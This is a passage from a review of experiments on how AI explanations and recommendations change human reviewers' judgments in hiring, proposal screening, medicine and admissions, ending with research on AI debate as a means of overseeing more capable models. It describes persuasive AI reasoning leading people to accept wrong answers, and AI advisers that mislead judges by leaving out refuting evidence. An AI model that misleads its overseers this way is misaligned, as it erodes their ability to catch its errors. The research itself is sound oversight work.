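The last column somewhat exaggerates the damage. It shows the change in each group's accuracy from the first half to the second. In the first half the AI was the better judge, so people who saw its reasoning and agreed with it more were already slightly more accurate. Part of their smaller improvement therefore reflects a higher starting point. Chen and colleagues describe the early benefit as modest, but it would account for some of the 3.2-point gap between the groups shown no reasoning and extensive reasoning.

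A brief argument worked as well as one three times as thorough. Sun and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between showing a rationale immediately, after a delay, or only when people pressed a button. If people were weighing the arguments, the more thorough one should have had more effect. The results fit better with the idea that readers treat the presence of reasoning as a sign of competence.

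### Why the results differ

The experiments put their participants in very different positions.

| Experiment | Means of checking the answer | Own answer first? | Extra information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Websites, for half the questions | No | No |
| Palod and colleagues | Very little | Only if they knew the answer | No |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Solving the problem, questioning the chatbot | Not required | No |
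| Marusich and colleagues | None before deciding | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten past decisions | Yes | Yes, for half the applicants |

Reviewers' ability to check the reasoning best explains these results. Kim's links reduced agreement with wrong answers because they led to evidence that Theta had not written, and the contradiction about Brazil reduced it because readers could test the claim with a simple division. Lim's participants could compare each step with the problem in front of them. Marusich's participants had only a description of a stranger and a paragraph interpreting the same facts, so the paragraph contained nothing they could show to be wrong.

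People who had committed themselves to an answer were clearly still open to persuasion, so answering first gave less protection than one might expect. Among Chen's participants with the same information as the AI, extensive reasoning raised agreement by only two percentage points, whereas Kim's explanations raised it by five for wrong answers and eleven for right ones. But Chen's participants already agreed with the AI almost 89% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Comparing odds allows for this. The reasoning raised the odds of agreement by about 24% in the first half of Chen's experiment and 31% in the second. Kim's explanations raised the odds of following a wrong answer by 34%, although the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

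People disagreed with the AI more when they had information it lacked, and showing its reasoning reduced that effect by a little under a quarter. Chen's participants knew exactly which fact the AI lacked, which made their task unusually easy. A recruiter who has met an applicant may not know whether the tool's data already include something similar to what the recruiter learned.

The displays also differed in whether they could include the model's false starts. Palod's traces were DeepSeek R1's raw output, including any false starts. Chen and colleagues had a model streamline Gemini's reasoning into arguments that all ended at the recommendation, and Kim's and Marusich's explanations were written to support an answer. Only the raw traces seemed to help people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, although the sample was small. An experiment could test whether the false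 starts matter by showing reviewers the same traces with and without them. The summaries that commercial systems display are closer to traces with the false starts removed.

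## Expert reviewers and reviewers who know what the algorithm does not

Most participants in the experiments so far were online volunteers or students, and many knew little about what they were judging. People who review for a living know more. A recruiter who has hired forty warehouse supervisors knows that forklift training is easy to arrange, and can tell without looking anything up that a missing certificate is a poor reason to reject someone. Experienced reviewers can check reasons faster and are more likely to find errors, so they should catch bad reasons that volunteers miss.

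There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A language model can write in the vocabulary of any profession, and an explanation that reads like a competent colleague's work may be most convincing to professionals who are used to working with such colleagues. Professionals also review far more cases than a volunteer who sees a dozen, so they have more incentive to accept an explanation and move on.

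Expertise is different from having information about the case that the algorithm lacks. An experienced recruiter may know nothing about an applicant beyond what is in the file, while a new recruiter who used to work with the applicant may know a lot.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds start-ups that tackle social problems. It gets thousands of applications a year, and its staff reject about half before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the 2024 version of a study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested AI assistance in this first screening.

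The participants were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 community screeners (mostly business undergraduates). Together they made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals, drawn at random from the 531 entries to a competition on health equity. They had to pass or reject each proposal on five criteria. MIT Solve regards three as factual, such as whether the team has at least a prototype. The other two are matters of judgment, such as whether the proposal is good enough to deserve an outside judge's time.

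GPT-4 gave a verdict on each criterion. The researchers made GPT-4 strict because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and it passed 20 of the 48. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: without recommendations, with GPT-4's verdicts alone, or with the verdicts and a narrative explanation for each. Even the verdicts-only screen displayed sub-conclusions, because it showed a pass or fail on every criterion. A clock counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal.

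Screeners who couldn't see GPT-4's verdicts agreed with them 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% among those who saw the verdicts and 75% among those who also saw the narratives. Most of the increase therefore came from showing the verdicts. Adding the narratives made little difference overall, but a larger difference appears when the recommendations are separated by kind. The table, calculated from Lane and colleagues' regressions, shows how often screeners agreed with each kind.

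| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdicts only | Verdicts and narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

Narratives had no detectable effect on agreement when GPT-4 approved a proposal or rejected it on factual grounds, but they raised agreement by a further 11.5 points (*p* = 0.006) when it rejected one on a matter of judgment. Screeners can check whether an application includes a prototype without a narrative, but nothing in an application can prove that it is good enough, so they had little evidence to set against a well-written argument that it wasn't. This pattern is consistent with the view that ease of checking determines whether explanations make reviewers more or less critical. However, that view would also predict that narratives help people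 spot factual mistakes, and the averages show no clear sign of that.

Experts responded to the AI much as the students did, except in approvals, where narratives swayed mainly the non-experts. The "experts" were people affiliated with MIT Solve, who did not necessarily know about health care or engineering. With 72 experts, a moderate difference could also have gone undetected.

### Clicks as a sign of scrutiny

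Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the 20 staff members. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion and gave its reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Multiplying the number of clicks by about 2.7 went with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the pattern among screeners without AI. But when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of judgment and gave only its verdict, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject the proposal too.

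The researchers think that screeners who saw only a "fail" looked through the proposal to find out why GPT-4 had failed it, whereas those given a narrative didn't need to. That is plausible, but the screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with a rejection had the most reason to look for evidence against it. Similarly, the dermatologists who edited a model's concepts may have done so because they doubted its diagnosis. Rejecting a proposal also required screeners to select the criterion it had failed, and this extra step may explain some of the general link between clicking and rejecting.

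In an interview for Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Léonard Boussioux described the experts as more critical of the AI's suggestions than the other screeners. Most of the time they still agreed with the AI after reading more closely, so it saved them no time. Agreeing after careful review isn't overreliance, but an organisation that adopts such a tool to cut its workload would gain little from it.

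### Did the narratives improve the decisions?

Because GPT-4 was stricter than the screeners, following it more closely could have made their decisions better or worse. The team's answer has become less favourable to narratives over time. In a supplementary analysis in the 2024 version, people who saw only the verdicts picked proposals that outside judges rated more highly than either other group's picks.

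The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), gave this result much more prominence. Screeners made better decisions with either AI display than with no AI. They complied more with narratives than with verdicts alone, but their decisions were no better. Lane and colleagues traced the extra compliance to the narratives' persuasiveness and their consistency across the five criteria. The effect of consistency resembles the result of the used-car experiment, in which people followed an AI more when its separate verdicts agreed. Lane and colleagues also found signs that narratives made screeners more likely to reject promising but unconventional proposals.

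*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a news article, quotes the 2026 version of the paper. The article reports that verdicts alone improved decisions, as judged against an independent panel of experts, but verdicts with narratives did not. The narratives made screeners especially likely to go along with rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives", which are rejections of proposals that the panel would have passed. The paper attributes the loss of corrective overrides to narratives "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

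A company blog post, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, adds that the panel had four members and that narratives also reduced the number of weak proposals that screeners let through. If that is right, the narratives mostly made screeners harsher, so they rejected more good proposals as well as more weak ones. That was probably a bad tradeoff at this stage, because a weak proposal that gets through takes up some of an outside judge's reading time, but nobody looks again at a good one that a screener has rejected.

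The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the narratives changed decisions. The reason is less certain because the evidence that people stopped verifying comes from comparing screeners whose behavior was not randomly assigned. The standard of quality is also less objective than in an experiment on mazes or sparrows, because it relies on four experts, who can also misjudge an unconventional idea.

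### Medical students and explained diagnoses

Medical cases usually have an agreed answer, so researchers can separate the effects of right and wrong advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues did this in *AI Transparency Paradox* with 257 students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 points of probability among five diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time. About half of the students also saw clinical reasons for it, for example that pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white-cell count pointed to a particular diagnosis. The students' pay depended on how much probability they gave the correct diagnosis.

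When the AI's advice was right, students' final diagnoses were correct 87.4% of the time on average without explanations and 93.7% with them. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 14.3% and 9.4%. The paper's estimates of the gain range from 4.3 to 6.3 points, and those of the loss from 4.4 to 4.9. The explanations had a net benefit of 3.3 points because the AI was right most of the time. That benefit would disappear if a point lost when the advice was wrong mattered about three and a half times as much as a point gained when it was right.

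The averages don't show who gained and who lost. This table splits the cases by whether the student's own first choice was right, and gives the probability students assigned to the correct diagnosis.

| First choice | AI's advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
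| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When the AI was right, seeing its reasons helped students who had started with the wrong diagnosis gain nearly 14 points. Students who had started with the correct diagnosis lost 44 points when the AI gave wrong advice without reasons, and more than 14 further points when it included them. Khanna and colleagues write in their introduction that the most uncertain students suffered this further loss, but their results show it among the students who had started with the correct diagnosis.

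The students had reason to lower their confidence somewhat when the AI disagreed with them. Suppose a student gives the correct diagnosis 80%, and an AI that is right 73% of the time favours a different one. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the wrong diagnoses, as Khanna and colleagues assume, a student who had divided the other 20% equally among the four wrong diagnoses should cut the 80% to 54%. A student who had put all of it on the AI's choice should cut the 80% to 27%, the lowest figure that any split justifies. The students averaged 36% after advice without reasons and 21% after advice with reasons. The comparison is rough because the averages include students who began less sure, but it suggests that the explanations led students to defer more than was sensible.

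The team calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the changes students made. For right advice, the required accuracy was 84% when students saw no explanation and 88% when they saw one, so most of the overestimate occurred even without explanations. For wrong advice, the figures were 76% and 79%.

The experiment also varied the form of the advice. Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by about 3 points among students who saw a single diagnosis (from 10.4% to 7.3%) and by nearly 7 among those who saw probabilities (from 18.2% to 11.6%). Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do more harm when they accompany probabilities. But the drop was larger with probabilities because accuracy without reasons was higher, and students who saw probabilities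 with reasons still did slightly better on these cases than students who saw a single diagnosis without reasons.

### Practising clinicians and wrong advice

These participants were students, and a doctor with twenty years' practice might be harder to influence. But in the European Data Protection Supervisor's antidepressant example, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations misled qualified clinicians too. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), which reports that experiment, compared the clinicians' choices with the consensus of specialists in psychiatric drugs and found no significant overall improvement from the recommendations.

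An explanation can be easy to read but hard to check. It is hard to predict which antidepressant will suit a particular patient, for example, so a clinician has few facts with which to refute a plausible reason for recommending one.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tried to make the flaw visible. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians about patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. For the biased models, the highlights fell on areas with little bearing on the disease, which gave clinicians who examined them grounds for distrusting the model.

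| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with highlights | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with highlights | −9.1 points |

The highlights recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know beforehand that an AI model could be biased in this way. In the biographies experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, almost anyone could see that "she" was a bad reason to call someone a teacher. But a coloured patch over a rib shows only which part of the image influenced the model, not how, so the clinician has to work out the bad reason before rejecting it.

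Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of explaining a simulated AI's advice on chest X-rays. One marked the suspicious area on the patient's X-ray, and the other compared the image with X-rays from earlier patients. The study had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight X-rays with the AI's advice. When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the comparison. When the advice was wrong, they made the correct diagnosis 23.6% of the time with the marked area and 26.1% with the comparison.

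Marking the area also made decisions quicker. A radiologist can inspect a marked patch of lung in seconds, so the advice should have been easy to check, but the physicians were no better at detecting when it was wrong. They missed about three-quarters of the AI's errors with either explanation. Some would no doubt have made the same mistakes without the AI. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many of their mistakes the explanations caused.

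Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that explaining the advice with marks on the image helped physicians who didn't specialise in reading X-rays much more than it helped radiologists. All the advice in the experiment was correct. Non-specialists who depend on the marks when they are right may well depend on them when they are wrong, but the experiment couldn't test this.

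### Explanations that clinicians hardly used

In several other medical experiments, explanations had little influence of any kind. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI's suggested doses influenced their prescriptions, but adding a chart of the features behind the suggestion had no further effect. Neither the doctors' experience nor their attitudes to AI predicted how they used the advice. Their ratings of the chart's usefulness were also unrelated to whether it had changed their prescriptions.

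*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the relevant parts of the scan were also highlighted, though the gain from highlighting could be due to chance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 clinicians diagnosed throat infections remotely. They detected 60% to 62% of infections whether the AI's prediction came with the features behind it, similar examples, or only figures on the AI's general performance.

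Clinicians who see highlights or feature charts have to supply the argument themselves. The medical students saw the argument written out, which may be why the reasons moved them in both directions. Settling this would require an experiment that gives the same doctors both kinds of explanation for the same cases.

More recent trials show that doctors do act on written advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, had 50 American physicians assess a patient with chest pain by watching a video, then reconsider their answers with advice from GPT-4. Many changed their answers, and accuracy rose by 17 or 18 points.

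In another trial, doctors trained to be wary of AI were still misled by its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with sound recommendations.

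*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (September 2026) tested ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors, who predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's explained predictions. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases that doctors identified, rose from 68% to 83% among specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others, so the specialists were just as ready to use the model. Specificity, the share of negative cases identified, fell slightly, which suggests that some of the gain in sensitivity came from doctors saying "yes" more often.

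None of these three trials had a group that saw the advice without the reasons. They show that doctors use AI advice, sometimes to their patients' benefit, but not what the reasons contributed.

### Admissions officers who barely moved with the score

Professionals don't always defer to algorithms. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university where admissions officers see a model's prediction, on a scale from 1 to 10, of how likely each applicant is to be admitted. They built two models of almost equal accuracy from slightly different years of past data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 round, and chance determined which score the officers saw.

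Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points (*p* = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not consistently produce larger effects, and of the few significant effects, some were positive and some negative. Applicants with high scores were admitted far more often than those with low scores, but this seems to be mainly because the models were good at predicting what the officers would decide anyway.

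The officers plainly didn't follow the score mechanically, but it could still have influenced some borderline decisions. The two scores differed by only about two steps on average. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of 0.42 percentage points raises their chances by about a tenth. The 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 1.1 points, and the upper end would raise their chances by more than a quarter.

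The officers also had less to defer to than the screeners at MIT Solve. The display showed a score without a recommendation or reasons, and the university intended it partly as a guide to which files to read first. No score automatically admitted or eliminated an applicant. The officers could read letters of recommendation that the models had never processed, and they were choosing a class to meet several aims that a prediction about one applicant doesn't capture. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can use a score without deferring to it, but it did not test whether a paragraph of reasons beside the score would have changed their behaviour.

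### What protects a reviewer

Experience partly protects reviewers from an algorithm's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a classification that supposedly came from an AI. When it was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25%, and even the most experienced only 45%. The AI gave no reasons, so these results show how much experience helps without an explanation. Expertise also doesn't guarantee effort. The professional recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on résumés because their algorithm was good.

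Information that the algorithm lacks probably protects reviewers more reliably, because it gives them a definite reason to disagree. An experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and two colleagues tested 180 radiologists with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. Reviewers with private information can therefore still rely too little on the algorithm. Seeing the AI's reasoning can also weaken the protection that private information gives, since the hiring managers studied by Chen and colleagues made less use of what they alone knew when they saw it.

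The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. The countdown at MIT Solve may have encouraged screeners to lean on the narratives, but it ran in every condition, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Extra time alone evidently doesn't keep reviewers from being misled. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, about five times as long per case as the screeners, and the planted errors still misled them. A heavy workload doesn't always make reviewers defer to the algorithm, either. The university in the admissions experiment had introduced the scores partly because applications were rising, and its officers still made up their own minds.

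Some of the best evidence on accountability comes from call workers at a child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Lee and colleagues describe work by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that the workers followed an algorithm's recommendation less often when the displayed score was a mistaken estimate of the risk, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. The workers were therefore able to distinguish between good and bad recommendations in real work without any explanation from the algorithm. They had other information about each case, so the result doesn't show that having to justify overrides to a supervisor helped. The requirement may have discouraged only the overrides that they couldn't defend.

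The rules for using a tool also affect how much weight people give it. Judges in Virginia received risk scores but did not have to follow them. Their sentences partly followed the scores, but they were lenient to young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk, and they used the scores less over time. In Kentucky, a bail reform turned an algorithm's score into a recommended default that judges could override. They overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

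## Designs meant to keep reviewers critical

The physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors even after taking a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Since training may not be enough, designers have also tried changing the interface. Some designs make reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation. Others replace the usual one-sided explanation with questions, evidence or an opposing argument.

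### Deciding first, waiting, or asking for advice

Medicine has long used cognitive forcing functions, steps such as a checklist or a pause that interrupt a snap judgment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built three of them into a decision-support tool. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

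On the ordinary screens, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once. In one forcing design, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In a third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

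| | No AI | Ordinary screens | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (*b*) | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 points but barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people followed the AI on about 72% of the meals it got right with the ordinary screens and 67% with the forcing designs. Per 100 meals, the forcing designs therefore led people to correct nearly five more of the AI's errors but reject nearly four more of its right answers. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 8 points to 19, so they did get better at telling good advice from bad. But on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people working alone.

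The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the slowest. A 30-second wait would add 100 minutes to a batch of two hundred job applications. People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary screens (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance.

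Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing designs may mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. Others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally at identifying the ingredient.

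Answering first doesn't make people immune to persuasion, as the experiments with hiring managers and medical students showed.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

A designer could also show only part of an explanation, so that the reviewer has to work out the rest. In two experiments described in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of weighted links, and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

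Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This doesn't fit the theory behind the design, which predicts that the extra mental work should make partial explanations more effective. Full explanations probably did better because people can check the explanations in both tasks, for example by adding up the lengths along a route, and leaving out half of the route makes checking slower. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly found that overreliance in maze tasks fell as the AI's mistakes became easier to see.

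Partial explanations might work better than full ones when the full explanation persuades people without giving them anything to check, as the narratives at MIT Solve seem to have done. This is only a guess, because neither of these tasks resembles the one at MIT Solve.

### Questions in place of reasons

A hiring tool could display the question "Does this job require a forklift certificate on the first day?" instead of "Rejected because the applicant has no forklift certificate". The recruiter then has to decide whether the missing certificate justifies a rejection.

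Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested such questions on 204 people, who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People who saw the AI's information as questions recognised flawed statements better than both people who had no help and people who saw ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the team developed the system, the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

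The comparison is impressive because the ordinary explanations were never wrong, but for the same reason the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the AI errs. If a tool misreads an application, its question will be about the wrong thing and may draw the recruiter's attention away from the mistake. The gain was also specifically on flawed statements. Questions that hint at a gap in an argument could produce such a gain by making people more suspicious of every statement.

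Experts may find questions less useful. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, added five questions to a copy of a tool that predicts how well treatments for back pain will work. One question was whether a 47-year-old patient's age mattered, given a warning threshold of 50. Another was when the patient's earlier surgery took place, because the tool counted an operation from twenty years ago the same as a recent one.

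The six spine specialists who tried the questions said they would not help them reflect much, since they already considered most of the factors raised or thought them unimportant. They did think the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day and for teaching novices where the tool falls short. They wanted questions that they could answer and act on, about things outside their normal reasoning. Such questions are hard to generate automatically. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, a few mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin, that were not in the patient data.

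### Evidence without a recommendation

Most tools recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI, in which the tool gives evidence for and against each option and the reviewer weighs it. The recruiter would see the evidence for and against inviting the applicant, but no recommendation to reject them.

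The main argument for the design is that people already tend to reason by comparing rival hypotheses. The main argument against it is that it takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and that the extra work makes most sense when stakes are high and there is time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale, which probably includes reviewing two hundred applications by Friday.

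In the first experiment, reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people classed houses as low, medium or high in price from six features. They were more accurate and relied less on the AI when they saw evidence for and against each option than when they saw either a recommendation or an explanation alone. However, people who saw evidence for and against each option also rejected slightly more good advice than those who saw a recommendation.

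Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a different result. In that study, 375 people in Germany each estimated four strangers' chances of earning more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and sick days. The evidence showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered a statistical model's estimate. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, people clicked one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against.

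Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Display | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
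| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.154), partly because four estimates per person make the scores noisy. Still, people were least accurate with Miller's version, and they took significantly longer with all three displays that included evidence than with the recommendation alone. Of the people with buttons, 62.6% opened both kinds of evidence every time. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the stranger's characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Kornowicz suspects they left some of the thinking to the model.

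Evidence that was always visible didn't help significantly either, so the buttons can't fully explain the disappointing result. The kind of evidence may matter more. Participants couldn't check whether the model had given a university degree the right weight. Both sets of bars also came from the same model as the hidden recommendation, so participants could probably guess it by seeing which set was longer. By contrast, Google DeepMind's fact-checkers benefited from quotations from outside sources.

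A tool can also show a conflicting recommendation alongside its own. Two models with similar accuracy often disagree about individual cases. *Dissenting Explanations* describes an experiment in which people judging whether reviews were deceptive also saw a conflicting prediction and the reasons for it. They relied less on wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy did not fall. If their accuracy stayed exactly the same, they must also have rejected more correct predictions.

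### One adviser or two debaters

The idea of opposing arguments is most developed in research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the adviser. An adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to find and quote that passage, so the judge doesn't have to search for it.

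Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate helped when the debaters were human but not when they were AI models. The models quoted the story less than half as often as people did and tended to repeat themselves.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite result with better models. Debaters argued for three rounds about a science-fiction story, and software marked each quotation that really came from the text. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with one adviser, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Letting judges question the debaters did not make them more accurate. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater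 with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

The team had selected these 21 judges from 30, and the judges had practised for five weeks. Later studies used less prepared judges and questions on which people had their own opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners were already in commercial service when the United States restricted them in the 1970s. Its five experiments had 507 human participants in total, most of whom saw some form of debate.

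| Study | Judges' accuracy with debate | With one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Carro and colleagues emphasise the change within each group. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser. But the debate group happened to start below 50%, and guessing again would have moved its accuracy back towards 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference in final accuracy. A vote among several judges, weighted by their confidence, reached 65.3% accuracy. Discussion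 among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that judges did worse with one adviser than with debate when that adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Most decision-support tools are right more often, so the comparison favors debate. In the 2023 experiment, judges with one human adviser averaged 74% accuracy. Advisers with the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was right. If they treated a better adviser the same way, they would exceed the 84% accuracy they achieved with debate when that adviser was right more than 86% of the time. They would still catch only 60% of the adviser's errors, so debate could remain worthwhile where missed errors are especially harmful.

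Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested opposing arguments with a model that was usually right. Their 192 participants answered hard questions on medicine, law and an invented language after chatting with the model. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. They ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone, but they had not improved reliably more than the others. They did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong, but their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

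Debate has worked best when the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot, and when the judge can trust their quotations from it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without quotations the judge can trust, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. In earlier studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

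A recruiter already has the application, so they learn less from a debate about it. Khan's debates were up to 900 words long, which takes nearly four minutes to read, while the recruiter could read the whole application in three. A debate would be more useful for a file too long to read in full, such as a portfolio of work samples, though none of these studies tested that.

### Fluent reasons or a stated probability

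An easier way to make people doubt a recommendation is to show the algorithm's uncertainty. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with fluent explanations in three experiments on university students, who earned ten shekels for each right answer.

The first experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the important parts of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81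 out of 5 without making them more accurate.

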